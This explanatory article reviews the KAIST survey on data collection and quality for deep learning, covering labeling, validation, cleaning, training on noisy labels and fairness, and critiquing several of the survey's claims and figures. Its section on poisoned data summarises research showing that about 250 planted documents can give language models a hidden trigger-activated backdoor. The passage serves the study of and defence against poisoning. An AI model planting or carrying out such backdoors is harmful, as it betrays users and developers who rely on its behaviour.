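# The KAIST survey "Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning"

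## What is the survey, and how did it come to be written?

*Data collection and quality challenges in deep learning* (2023), by Whang, Roh and colleagues, is a survey article about the data used to train deep learning models. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. The survey covers how to collect and label data, find and correct errors, and train a usable model when errors and bias remain. Four researchers in South Korea wrote it and posted a first version on the preprint server arXiv in December 2021. The VLDB Journal, which specialises in databases, published a revised version in January 2023. The survey is intended for researchers and practitioners who need a starting point, and it favours breadth over depth.

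### Features, labels and errors

Most of the methods in the survey concern supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Each example has features, the input values that describe it, and a label, the answer the model should learn to give. *A Survey on Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Roh, Heo and Whang, 2018) gives the example of detecting scratched or dented gears in a factory that makes them. The features are the pixel values of a photograph of a gear, and the label is "normal" or "defective".

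The model is a function f with a large number of adjustable values, written θ. Training looks for values of θ that make the average error over the n examples small:

(1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the features of example i and yᵢ is its label. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. In practice, the training algorithm takes a small batch of examples, computes the model's predictions, changes θ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

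The formula doesn't distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. If an inspector labelled scratched gears "normal", training makes the model more likely to pass scratched gears. If the factory took few photographs on one production line, errors on that line barely change the average, so the model can do badly there while its overall score looks good. Someone who can slip examples into the training set can also deliberately change the model's behaviour, which is called data poisoning.

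Cleaning training data can improve a model's accuracy. In *Machine Learning and Big Data* (2019), Stonebraker and Rezig described a project at Massachusetts General Hospital to classify two-second segments of brain recordings from sleeping patients. Physicians labeled 8,346 segments by hand, and a clustering method spread those labels to about 37 million more, with some mistakes. Automatically cleaning the training data raised the model's accuracy by 7%.

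Roh and colleagues gave two reasons why data collection had become a bottleneck. First, deep networks derive their own features from raw input, which saves people the work of choosing and computing them, but they may need far more labeled examples than older methods. Second, new applications often start with almost no labeled data. A factory that launches a new product, for instance, has no photographs of its defects.

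### The authors and their earlier work

Three of the four authors were at KAIST, a science and technology university in Daejeon. Steven Euijong Whang and Jae-Gil Lee were associate professors in different schools, and Yuji Roh was a doctoral student. The fourth, Hwanjun Song, had just finished a doctorate at KAIST and moved to the AI laboratory of Naver, a Korean internet company.

Whang came to the subject from databases and industry. After a doctorate at Stanford, Whang worked at Google Research from December 2012 to January 2018 and co-developed the data infrastructure of TensorFlow Extended, Google's platform for running machine learning projects end to end. Whang then joined KAIST and leads its Data Intelligence Lab.

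The survey grew out of three earlier pieces of work. The oldest is the 2018 survey by Roh, Geon Heo and Whang, which covered only data collection. It divided the subject into acquiring data, labeling data, and improving existing data or models, and offered a flow chart for choosing among them. For example, a data scientist at the gear factory who has no images installs cameras, and crowd workers can then label the pictures if there is money to pay them. The 2021 survey keeps this division and covers it briefly, as an update.

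*Data Collection and Quality Challenges for Deep Learning* (Whang and Lee, 2020) followed as a tutorial at VLDB, a leading database conference. Its title was nearly the same as the survey's, and it already covered data collection, validation, cleaning, and fair and robust training, in that order. All four authors then taught *Machine Learning Robustness, Fairness, and their Convergence* (2021), a three-hour tutorial at KDD, a data mining conference, on 14 August. They spent 80 minutes on wrong labels, 50 on biased data and 30 on methods that handle both. The later parts of the survey cover these topics in the same order.

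The VLDB Journal received the manuscript on 12 December 2021, a day before the first version appeared on arXiv. A second arXiv version followed in August 2022 and a third, close to the published text, in December 2022. The journal accepted the article on 10 December 2022 and put it online on 3 January 2023.

### Data-centric AI

The subtitle, "A Data-Centric AI Perspective", refers to a movement that was then less than a year old. It was started by Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI and runs the computer vision company Landing AI. Ng launched it with a talk on 24 March 2021. In a letter to readers that day, *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2* (2021), he observed that for decades researchers had held benchmark datasets fixed and improved the code. He expected that for many applications, especially those with fewer than 10,000 examples,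 teams would progress faster by improving the data instead.

Most of Ng's cases came from factories. At one steel plant, two people were labeling the same kind of defect differently. A member of the team noticed and suggested a common rule, and by Ng's account the plant solved in two days a problem that had gone unsolved for many months. The approach works best in cases like this, where the dataset is specialised and people can inspect it and agree on what the labels mean.

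In *Ready, Set, Improve the Data!* (2021), Ng announced a competition to improve a dataset rather than, as is usual, a model. The dataset was a noisy collection of handwritten Roman numerals, and entries closed on 4 September 2021. According to KAIST-AIPRLab in *How We Won the First Data-Centric AI Competition*, entrants received 1,500 images and a model whose architecture they could not change, and could submit at most 10,000 images. That winning team was also from KAIST, but from a different laboratory than the survey's.

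On 14 December 2021, the day after the survey's first version appeared, Ng and others held a workshop on data-centric AI at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Ng counted 100 papers and eight invited speakers in *The NeurIPS Data-Centric AI Workshop Was Amazing!* (2021). The workshop's sessions covered many of the survey's topics: labeling, data synthesis, data quality, and responsibility and ethics. On 10 December, Whang had given a talk titled "Responsible AI: Model-centric and Data-centric Approaches" at a KAIST symposium.

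The practice of data-centric AI is older than its name. In *Toward Systematic Data Engineering* (2021), Ng defined it as the discipline of "systematically engineering the data" that AI systems need, and acknowledged that experienced practitioners had done this by hand for decades. *What Data‑Centric AI is Not*, from Stanford's Hazy Research, traces the techniques back through decades of mathematics and systems research, and argues that the new part is re-examining them for modern models. A retrospective from the Stanford AI Lab likewise describes a data-centric research agenda as central to AI progress well before anyone named it. The KAIST survey fits this account. Its authors had been teaching most of its contents since 2020, and the movement gave them a way to frame the material and a wider audience.

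### From the first version to the published one

The revision framed the survey more in terms of data-centric AI. The first version opens with "Software 2.0", Andrej Karpathy's term for programs produced by training on data rather than written by hand. The published version opens with data-centric AI and leaves Software 2.0 for the introduction. It also replaces the first version's citation for data-centric AI, Ng's competition, with an online resource hub that Ng's group launched after the workshop.

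The larger changes make the survey easier to navigate. The authors added a treatment of data integration, which combines data from several sources, and a column in the main table that lists the kind of data each technique handles. A decision tree now connects the techniques in one workflow, much as the 2018 flow chart did for data collection. The authors also explain how they chose papers, and a closing section gives their findings and expectations for the field.

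The abstract of the first version puts data preparation at 80–90% of the machine learning process. The published abstract weakens this to "a significant portion", and the introduction gives the share of time as 45% or even 80–90%.

### How much of the work is data preparation?

The range is wide because the sources counted different things. In 2018, Roh and colleagues wrote only that preparation takes up the majority of the time, and mentioned an IBM estimate of 70% for analytics projects. The 2020 tutorial gave a figure of 80–90%, which its abstract described as well known.

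One source for the high figure is a 2016 survey by CrowdFlower, a company whose business was collecting, cleaning and labeling data. CrowdFlower asked a small sample of about 80 data scientists what they spent the most time doing. Of these, 60% said cleaning and organizing data, and 19% said collecting data. ADTmag's *Data Scientists Love Jobs, Dislike What They Do Most* (2016) correctly reported the 60% as a share of respondents. Forbes reported it as a share of working time and added the 19% to reach "about 80%" of the work. Guess reproduced that passage in *Survey Shows Data Scientists Spend Most of Their Time Cleaning Data*. The two readings are far apart, because a person with five duties may spend more time on cleaning than on anything else and still give it only 30% of the week.

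The other source is the 2019 article by Stonebraker and Rezig, two database researchers at MIT. One of them had asked a data scientist at iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, how she spent her week. She said she spent 90% of her time finding, normalizing and cleaning data, and 90% of the rest fixing her own cleaning errors. In a 40-hour week, that leaves 24 minutes for everything else. Stonebraker and Rezig add that many other data scientists describe similar weeks, and that they had never met one who put the share of time spent on these tasks below 80%. These figures come from conversations, with no defined sample or record of hours, and one of the two researchers was a principal at Tamr, a company that sells data integration.

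Whang and colleagues take a second figure from the same article. They report "a common complaint in the industry" that research institutions spend 90% of their machine learning effort on algorithms and 10% on data preparation, when the proportions should be reversed. Stonebraker and Rezig did not measure this split either. In the article, they call it "our favorite complaint" and say only that institutions "appear" to divide their effort that way.

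The 45% comes from a 2020 industry survey of data scientists, and other surveys give similar or lower values. In 2017, 51% of CrowdFlower's respondents said collecting, labeling, cleaning and organizing data took up most of their time, which is again a share of people, not hours. Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, asked about time in 2018. Its respondents said they spent about 11% of a typical project gathering data and 15% cleaning it, roughly a quarter in all. The total depends heavily on what counts as preparation, since exploring a dataset to understand it can be classed as preparation or as analysis.

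"A significant portion" is therefore about as strong a claim as the evidence supports, and the authors were right to use it in the abstract. Unfortunately, they kept the 80–90% figure in the introduction. Their case for better data hardly needs it, because wrong labels harm a model however long they took to collect.

### The four topics and the case for joining them

The published version covers the field roughly in the order of the steps in a machine learning project. The table outlines the survey and shows the kinds of data that Whang and colleagues assign to each group of techniques.

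| Topic | Problem it addresses | Kinds of data |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Too few examples, or examples without good labels | Mostly any kind; tables for improving existing data |
| Data validation, cleaning and integration | Errors, deliberate poisoning, and sources that need combining | Tables and images; several kinds at once for integration |
| Robust training | Wrong or missing features and labels that remain at training time | Mostly images; any kind for missing features |
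| Fair training | Bias in the data that leads a model to discriminate | Any kind for measuring fairness; tables and some images for mitigation |

No technique in the authors' own table is specific to text, although many of those marked for any kind of data apply to it.

Within each topic, the authors chose papers to cover its diverse areas and preferred prominent ones with many citations. They also added recent techniques that had few citations but that they judged promising, partly from their experience with the tutorials. Because these criteria depend heavily on judgment, another team could not reproduce the selection from them. A systematic review makes that possible by fixing its search terms and exclusion rules in advance. The survey is better read as a selective overview of the literature by four specialists.

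The survey's main argument concerns the divisions between research fields. Database researchers have traditionally studied data collection, validation and cleaning. Robust training belongs to machine learning and security, and fair training to machine learning and a separate fairness community. Whang and colleagues noted in their KDD tutorial that work on robustness typically uses images, while work on fairness typically uses structured data such as tables. Yet researchers in both areas try to repair flaws in the same training sets. Whang and colleagues conclude that data-centric AI will need all these methods in one framework, and they consider the database community well placed to build it.

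This is partly advocacy, since the authors were writing for a database journal. But they also have a technical reason, because fixing one flaw can worsen another. A method that discards examples with suspicious labels may remove too many from a group that had few to begin with, making the model less fair to that group.

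## How does the survey say to obtain, label, check and clean data?

The survey begins with how to get more data. Whang and colleagues advise a team that has too little to look for existing datasets and augment the examples it already has, and to create new data only as a last resort. The survey then covers how to label the data and check it for errors.

### Finding and making data

A large company's datasets are spread across many storage systems, and nobody has a complete list. Google's Goods system compiles one by crawling the storage systems and recording each dataset's size, columns and provenance (which jobs created and read it). The datasets' owners don't have to do anything, and employees can search the resulting catalogue of tens of billions of datasets. Google Dataset Search, the public version, mainly covers scientific data and relies on owners to publish descriptions that Google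 can index.

Teams often need to combine the datasets they find. The survey's part on data integration deals with multimodal data, such as camera images and laser scans of the same street, which teams have to match up before a model can learn from both.

Data augmentation makes new labeled examples from existing ones. The first version of the survey defined it as adding outside data, which did not fit the methods it described. At the gear factory, an engineer could rotate or brighten a photograph of a dented gear and keep the label "defective". The change must leave the label true, which heavy blurring might not do because it could hide the dent. AutoAugment automates the choice of changes. A controller proposes a set of changes, each with a probability and a strength. The system then trains a model on the changed data and judges the proposal by the model's accuracy on separate validation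 data.

Mixup blends two examples and their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

With λ = 0.7, blending a photo of a normal gear with one of a defective gear gives a double image labeled "70% normal, 30% defective". No real gear looks like this, but training on such blends pushes the model to change its predictions gradually between examples, which often makes it more accurate on new data.

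The survey also covers generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake examples and another is trained to tell them from real ones. These need plenty of real data and cannot produce anything completely different from it, so they are of little use to a factory with a dozen pictures of a new defect. Such a factory has to create data, either by paying crowd workers to find or produce examples or by using a simulator, if one exists for its field. One such simulator, Crash to Not Crash, generates driving data. Varying a simulator's settings widely produces a broader range of realistic scenes.

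### Labeling

If some examples already have labels, a team can use self-training. The team trains a model on the labeled examples, applies it to the unlabeled ones, adds the most confident predictions to the training set as if they were true labels, and repeats. But confident mistakes also enter the training set, and the next model learns from them.

A team with no labels but some money can hire crowd workers, or experts if the task requires them. Active learning reduces the cost by having people label the examples that are likely to improve the model most, often those with the least certain predictions. For example, labeling a gear that the model rates 51% likely to be defective usually improves the model more than labeling one it rates at 99%.

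Weak supervision produces many imperfect labels automatically. The survey's main example is Snorkel, a Stanford system that Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) presented in *Snorkel* as a way to train models without hand-labeling any training data. Users write labeling functions, short programs that each predict a label using a simple rule. In the first version of the survey, Whang and colleagues illustrate this with three functions that check for suggestive but inconclusive signs of spam: words like "subscribe", short text and a lack of strong opinions.

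Snorkel combines the guesses into a probability. Suppose that half of all messages are spam, that the keyword function is right 90% of the time and the other two 60% of the time, and that they make their errors independently. A long, opinionated message contains the word "subscribe". The keyword function outputs "spam" and the others output "not spam", so a majority vote would let the message through. Weighting each output by its accuracy gives odds in favour of spam of

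(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4,

or a probability of 80%. Nobody tells Snorkel the accuracies. It estimates them from how often the functions agree with one another across the unlabeled data. A final model, such as a deep network, then trains on the messages and their probabilistic labels, and can pick up signs of spam that none of the rules mention.

The calculation is wrong if two functions largely repeat each other. If nearly all long messages are also opinionated, the second "not spam" adds almost no information, and the probability should be about 86%. Snorkel is designed to handle correlations the user does not know about, but it has to infer them from the same unlabeled data.

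In a user study, Ratner and colleagues found that experts built models 2.8 times faster with Snorkel than by hand labeling, and that these models performed 45.5% better on average than models trained on only seven hours of hand labels. Snorkel's models came within 3.6% on average of the performance of models trained on large hand-curated sets. Whang and colleagues report the same pattern from tests at Google, where Snorkel did better when there were few labels, and ordinary supervised learning caught up as labels accumulated.

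### When more data stops helping

Labels from any of these methods contain errors, and collecting more of them may not help. Whang and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Sheng and colleagues that plotted a model's accuracy against the number of training examples, for labels of differing quality. With poor labels, accuracy eventually stopped rising, even with more examples.

New examples have labeling errors at the same rate as the old ones. Random errors partly cancel out, but the model needs many more examples to reach the same accuracy as with correct labels. If there are two classes and the labels are right half the time, they carry no information, so adding more doesn't help. More photographs also don't help if inspectors always miss hairline scratches.

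The survey's remedy is to have several people label each example and take the majority. Suppose each labeler is right 70% of the time and they make their errors independently. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

Using three labelers per image raises label accuracy from 70% to 78.4%, and using five raises it to 83.7%. The returns diminish, and every extra label costs money. A budget of 3,000 labels covers either 3,000 images at 70% accuracy or 1,000 images at 78.4%. Relabeling therefore makes most sense when images are scarce or when adding more has stopped helping.

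The gain disappears if the labelers make the same mistakes. Suppose 30% of the gears have hairline scratches that every inspector misses, and the inspectors judge all the other gears correctly. Each inspector is right 70% of the time, and so is the majority, however many inspectors vote. To catch the scratches, the team needs better instructions or a better camera. Ng's steel plant solved a related problem with a common labeling rule, without additional votes. Majority voting can also reduce accuracy on hard tasks. If three labelers are each right only 40% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

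### Validation

Data validation means checking data for errors before training. This matters because bad data usually makes the model perform slightly worse rather than making training crash, so engineers may spend hours or days tracing the cause. Displaying simple statistics can reveal some errors early. For example, the open-source tool Facets shows the mean, the share of zeros and a histogram for each feature, so a user can quickly see if one class has hardly any examples.

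Other tools search many possible charts for those in which groups differ most. Some differences will arise by chance. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. The survey describes a method that gives the analyst a limited budget for such tests, which grows with each discovery but can run out.

TensorFlow Data Validation, part of the Google platform that Whang worked on, is for models that keep receiving new data. It works in a loop:

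1. The system summarises past data in a schema, which lists the expected features and the values they may take.
2. It compares each new batch of data with the schema.
3. It alerts the user to any departure and suggests a fix.
4. The user decides whether to correct the data or update the schema.

If a batch contains a country code that the schema does not list, the code may be a typing error, or the company may have started selling in a new country. A person has to decide which, because the answer cannot be determined from the statistics alone. Whang and colleagues report that hundreds of product teams at Google have used the system and that it checks several petabytes of data a day. Over 30 days, the most common anomalies included new features and values outside the expected range. A schema is well suited to finding these simple faults. It is much less useful for finding a scratched gear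 labeled "normal", because "normal" is a permitted value, or an error that was already common in the past data.

### Does cleaning improve the model?

Data cleaning corrects or removes the errors. As an example of an advanced method, the survey describes HoloClean, which combines several kinds of evidence to infer the most probable value. In a table of restaurants, it can use other restaurants with the same zip code to correct a wrong city, and an outside list of addresses to correct a wrong zip code.

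Whang and colleagues then warn that cleaning does not necessarily make a model more accurate, and can make it less accurate. They rely on *CleanML*, in which Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) tested automatic cleaning on 14 real datasets, with five types of error and seven kinds of model. For each combination, they split the data at random into training and test sets 20 times and compared performance with and without cleaning. They counted a difference only if it was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

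| Type of error | Cleaning better | No significant difference | Cleaning worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 143 | 80 | 71 |
| Outliers | 176 | 339 | 45 |
| Wrong labels | 85 | 70 | 27 |
| Inconsistent spellings | 7 | 49 | 0 |
| Duplicates | 12 | 75 | 25 |
| Total | 423 | 613 | 168 |

Cleaning helped in 35% of the 1,204 experiments, made no significant difference in 51% and did harm in 14%. For missing values, the experiments compared filling the gaps with deleting the incomplete records, since most of these models cannot train on data with gaps. HoloClean did no better at filling gaps than simple methods such as using the average.

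The row for wrong labels makes cleaning look more helpful than it is. Excluding those on missing values, half of the experiments cleaned the test data for a model that was already trained. Correcting a wrong test label can turn an apparent mistake into a correct prediction without changing the model. When Li and colleagues cleaned the training labels, performance improved in 17 experiments, fell in 20 and did not change significantly in 54. Also, most of the wrong labels were artificial, because only one dataset had real ones.

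Cleaning did harm mainly because the automatic methods made mistakes. Duplicate detectors deleted records that were not duplicates, and filled-in values were sometimes far from the truth. Careful manual cleaning led to better models than the best automatic method, both on the one dataset where people filled in the missing values and on the one where they corrected the labels.

The survey goes too far in saying that a suitable choice of model can eliminate the harm from cleaning. Li and colleagues also used validation data to choose the best model and cleaning method for each experiment. Cleaning outliers then no longer hurt performance, but cleaning duplicates still did in 3 of 8 cases and cleaning labels in 4 of 26. The seven models were also older types, such as decision trees, applied to tabular data. The only neural network was a small one in a side experiment, so CleanML provides little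 evidence about deep learning, the survey's main subject.

*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), a more recent paper, supports the view that the outcome depends on how many errors there are and how well the method finds them. It tested this on materials data of the kind that software extracts from scientific papers. With 15% of values wrong, the model's average error rose by 32%. Cleaning that also repaired values brought it back to within about 3% of its level on error-free data. But when the data had no errors, the cleaner still flagged 4.5% of the records, and deleting them made the model slightly worse. A sensible policy is to give suspicious records less weight or send them to a person for review.

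Systematic errors are harder to clean than random ones. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) tested errors chosen to do damage. On a dataset about employees, corrupting up to 25% of the data with wrong labels or biased selection left models worse than guessing, whichever cleaning method was used before training. This is a worst case, but real errors often have patterns too. Model confidence is a useful guide when checking labels. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) used agreement between models to find wrong labels in image and language benchmarks, and the method was more precise when the models were more confident.

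For language models, what counts as clean data depends on the task. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) compared training on raw and cleaned text across 18 benchmarks. Cleaning raised scores on some benchmarks, made little difference on others, and lowered scores on those that use informal language, probably because it had removed much of that language from the training text.

### Cleaning the records that matter most

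If automatic cleaning makes mistakes and human cleaning is expensive, it makes sense for people to clean the records that affect the model most. *ActiveClean* (Krishnan, Wang and colleagues, 2016) first trains a model on the dirty data. It then selects a batch of records, 50 by default, favouring those that are likely to be dirty and to change the model. An analyst cleans the batch, the system updates the model, and the cycle repeats until the analyst runs out of time or is satisfied.

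The update is the delicate step. The obvious approach is to put the corrected records back and retrain on everything, but a mixture of clean and dirty records can mislead a model more than dirty records alone. In one illustration, Krishnan and colleagues fit a line to points, some of which are shifted sideways. After they correct two of the points, the line slopes the wrong way. ActiveClean instead moves the model's parameters θ a small step, of size γ, using clean records only:

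θ ← θ − γ · (share still dirty × g_S + share already clean × g_C)

Here g_C is the average gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) over all the records cleaned so far. g_S is computed from the newly cleaned batch and represents all the records that are still dirty. The system deliberately picks influential records, so it gives each one less weight the more likely it was to be picked. On average, the step then points the same way as it would if the whole dataset were clean. The survey's first version describes the method as repeated training on cleaned data and omits this weighting, which the guarantee depends on.

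Krishnan and colleagues tested ActiveClean on nearly 250,000 records of payments from drug companies to doctors, to detect payments that broke the rules. Almost 40,000 records had inconsistencies, such as several spellings of "Pfizer". A model trained on the dirty data detected 66% of the forbidden payments, and one trained on fully cleaned data detected 97%. With ActiveClean, the rate reached 80% after the analyst had cleaned less than 1.6% of the records.

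Krishnan and colleagues guarantee that, with enough cleaning, ActiveClean's model approaches the one that fully clean data would produce. The guarantee requires a convex loss, for which steps downhill from any starting point lead to the lowest value. A deep network's loss has many local minima, so a network that starts from dirty data may settle in a different one from a network trained on clean data. For such losses, Krishnan and colleagues guarantee only that training reaches a local minimum. The guarantee also assumes that the analyst cleans every record correctly. If she consistently makes the same mistake, the model converges on the wrong answer. ActiveClean may still help with deep networks, but only experiments can show how much.

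### Poisoned data

Data poisoning differs from ordinary error because the attacker tries to avoid detection. Whang and colleagues connect the danger to dataset search, because anyone can publish a dataset, a search engine will index it, and a team may download it without knowing who altered it. Data sanitization tries to remove the poisoned examples before training, usually by discarding outliers. A simple filter deletes every example that is far from the average of its class.

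This works against careless attackers, but Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* why more careful attackers can defeat it. Outlier filters suit errors that occur independently, such as faulty sensor readings. An attacker can plan the poisoned examples together so that each one looks ordinary to the filter. With 3% poisoned data, their attacks raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% despite the defenses.

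The survey concludes from work by Koh and colleagues that no technique can adequately defend against carefully designed attacks. That conclusion is broader than the evidence, because Koh and colleagues tested five automated defenses, all with linear classifiers, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the clean training data and the test set. They did show that a filter's success against known attacks is weak evidence that it will stop new ones.

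Language models learn from huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stays nearly constant as models grow. Researchers used to measure the threat as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger models would be harder to poison. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At each size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

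The finding means that sanitization gets harder as datasets grow, because a defender must find roughly the same small number of poisoned documents in a larger collection. It does not show that an attacker could make a released model dangerous. The backdoor in the main experiments only made the model produce gibberish, and Anthropic limits the claim to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training developers do before release. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

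## What does it say to do about errors and bias that remain?

Some errors remain after checking and cleaning, so Whang and colleagues next cover how to train a usable model on flawed data. They classify the flaws by whether a value is wrong or missing and whether it is a feature or a label.

| | Noisy (wrong values) | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Adversarial training and related defenses | Filling the gaps, or learning from them |
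| Labels | Robust training | Semi-supervised and self-supervised learning |

The published version captions the grid "Types of data poisoning", which is misleading, because most wrong and missing values are accidents.

### Training on wrong labels

The survey reports that 8–38% of labels are wrong in several real datasets. It takes this figure from *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), an earlier survey that Song and Lee co-wrote, which gives the range as 8.0% to 38.5%. Researchers use these datasets to study label errors, so the range is weak evidence about datasets in general. In one of them, ANIMAL-10N, people had to tell apart animals that look alike, such as cheetahs and jaguars.

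A deep network has so many adjustable values that it can memorize any set of labels, right or wrong, and then do badly on new examples. But it usually learns the patterns that many examples share before it memorizes the exceptions, so if an example has a high loss early in training, its label may be wrong.

One response is to give doubtful examples less weight. Chang, Learned-Miller and McCallum (2017), in *Active Bias*, recorded the probability that the network gave to an example's label each time the example came up in training. The more these probabilities vary, the more weight the example gets. Suppose the probabilities for three gear photographs are:

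- 0.98, 0.99, 0.98: the network has already learned this one, so it gets little weight.
- 0.02, 0.01, 0.03: the label may be wrong, so this one also gets little weight.
- 0.30, 0.70, 0.50: the network is undecided and can still learn from this one, so it gets more weight.

Chang and colleagues wanted a method that works whether or not the labels are noisy. Their method reduced error on new data by 1% to 18%, even on training sets with few wrong labels.

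Weighting the examples keeps all of them in training, so wrong labels still have some influence and mistakes in the weighting can build up. It can also give more weight to a wrong label. When a network begins to memorize that label, its probability climbs from near 0 towards 1, and the example gets more weight because the change is large.

The alternative is to leave out suspicious examples altogether. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, trained only on the examples with the lowest loss. In a batch of ten with an assumed 40% of labels wrong, the method keeps the six with the lowest loss. It reaches that level gradually. In epoch T (the T-th pass through the data), the share it keeps is

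1 − τ · min(T/10, 1),

where τ is the assumed noise rate. With τ = 0.4, the method keeps eight of the ten examples in epoch 5 and six from epoch 10 onwards.

The KAIST survey doesn't mention that Co-teaching, a method from Han and colleagues, trains two networks at once, each on examples the other selected. The method is named for this exchange. A network trained on its own selections would keep reinforcing its mistakes, but two networks with different starting values tend to make different mistakes.

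Han and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after changing some of the labels. With "pair" errors, all the mislabeled images of a digit get the same wrong label, while with "symmetric" errors, the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine digits.

| Wrong labels | Standard training | Co-teaching | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, pair | 56.52% | 87.63% | 80.88% (MentorNet) |
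| 50%, symmetric | 66.05% | 91.32% | 90.05% (MentorNet) |
| 20%, symmetric | 94.05% | 97.25% | 98.80% (F-correction) |

Co-teaching did best when the noise was heavy. F-correction, which estimates how often labelers confuse each pair of classes and adjusts for it, did better at 20% noise, but its accuracy fell to 0.24% on the pair errors.

These tests favoured Co-teaching because Han and colleagues gave it the true noise rate. Even with the right rate, the number of wrong labels varies from batch to batch. If each label has a 40% chance of being wrong, the method discards four examples from a batch of ten, but 37% of such batches contain five or more wrong labels, so at least one gets through however well the loss ranks the examples. Larger batches, such as the 128 examples used in the experiments, vary proportionally less. The artificial errors were also unrelated to how difficult an image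 was, whereas real inspectors are more likely to mislabel a faint scratch than an obvious dent. Faint scratches also have high losses when their labels are correct, so the method discards some of the examples the network could learn most from.

Song, Kim and Lee (2019), in *SELFIE*, tried to avoid both weaknesses by correcting some labels and discarding only the examples they could not correct. In the batch of ten, SELFIE keeps the six examples with the lowest loss. For each of the other four, it checks the network's recent predictions (the team used 15). If a photograph is labelled "normal" but the network has consistently predicted "defective", SELFIE changes the label and uses the example. It leaves out examples whose predictions keep changing, which tend to become fewer as training goes on.

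On three image datasets with artificial errors, *SELFIE* lowered test error by up to 10.5 percentage points compared with Active Bias and Co-teaching. But it relies on consistent predictions, which can still be wrong. If the network always classifies gears with hairline scratches as normal, SELFIE will change their correct "defective" labels to "normal".

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) uses the remaining examples too. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses, one for examples with probably correct labels and one for the rest, so it estimates the split from the data instead of assuming a noise rate. It then ignores the suspicious labels but keeps the images as unlabeled data, which it labels with a version of MixMatch, one of the survey's main techniques for missing labels. MixMatch makes several altered copies of an image, averages the network's predictions for them, and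 pushes the average towards its most likely class. Like Co-teaching, DivideMix uses two networks, and each trains on the other's division of the data.

Li, Socher and Hoi report substantial improvements over earlier methods on several benchmarks. Dividing the losses into two groups works only if the groups are far enough apart. Whang and colleagues describe a case in which 40% of the labels were wrong and standard training made the network overconfident, so the groups were hard to separate. Penalising overconfidence early in training spread the losses out.

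Researchers still compare models to find wrong labels, as in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), but models trained on the same mistakes can give the same wrong answer.

### Missing values and altered inputs

A missing value can itself be informative. In MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records, how often a measurement is missing correlates with whether the patient died. Filling every gap with an average hides this. The survey's main example, GRU-D, instead tells the network which values are missing and how long ago the last measurement was. It also fills each gap with a blend:

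estimate = γ × last value + (1 − γ) × average

The weight γ shrinks over time at a rate the network learns. If a patient's last recorded heart rate was 120, the average is 80, and γ has fallen to 0.25, then the estimate is 90.

The survey's treatment of wrong features is its weakest part. Whang and colleagues say this part concerns poisoned training data, but researchers built the defenses it describes mainly against a different attack, in which someone alters an input to a finished model. This attack can work even when the training data is clean. For example, the attacker might make changes to a photograph's pixels that a person wouldn't notice but that cause the model to misclassify it.

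Adversarial training, for example, adds altered examples to the loss. In the notation used earlier, the version that Whang and colleagues gave in their first version is

α · ℓ(f(x; θ), y) + (1 − α) · ℓ(f(x + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ); θ), y).

The term ε · sign(∇ₓℓ) moves every pixel a small step ε in the direction that raises the loss. The model learns to give the same answer for the original and the altered photograph. This assumes the label y is correct, which may not be true of poisoned data.

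The other defenses have similar limits. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one produces, so whatever the first learned from poisoned data can pass to the second. Feature squeezing simplifies an input, such as by reducing its number of colours, and flags the input if the prediction changes a lot. If the model learned from poisoned data, both predictions may be wrong in the same way. MagNet detects altered inputs and moves them closer to normal ones, so it needs a reliable standard for what is normal.

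In 2020, Song, Lee and their co-authors correctly distinguished adversarial examples from corrupted training data, writing that attackers construct adversarial examples to deceive "an already trained model". The KAIST survey also supports its statement about corrupted training features with a paper whose title refers to attacks "at test time". A team that suspects its training data has been poisoned will find more relevant advice in the survey's part on sanitization.

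### Measuring fairness

The survey's best-known example of an unfair model is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. According to the news organisation ProPublica, COMPAS was far more likely to rate black defendants than white defendants as high risk.

To explain how to measure this, Whang and colleagues apply a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, to four people. It adds up weighted inputs and predicts that a person will commit a new crime if the total is at least 0. The weights are 2 for being black, 1 for being white and 1 for a previous crime, and a constant of −2 is added to the total.

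| Person | Total | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, previous crime | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | New crime | New crime |
| White, no previous crime | 1 − 2 = −1 | No crime | No crime |
| Black, previous crime | 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 | New crime | New crime |
| Black, no previous crime | 2 − 2 = 0 | New crime | No crime |

Y = 1 means the person commits a new crime, and Ŷ = 1 means the model predicts one. Each of the survey's three main measures compares a different probability between the groups.

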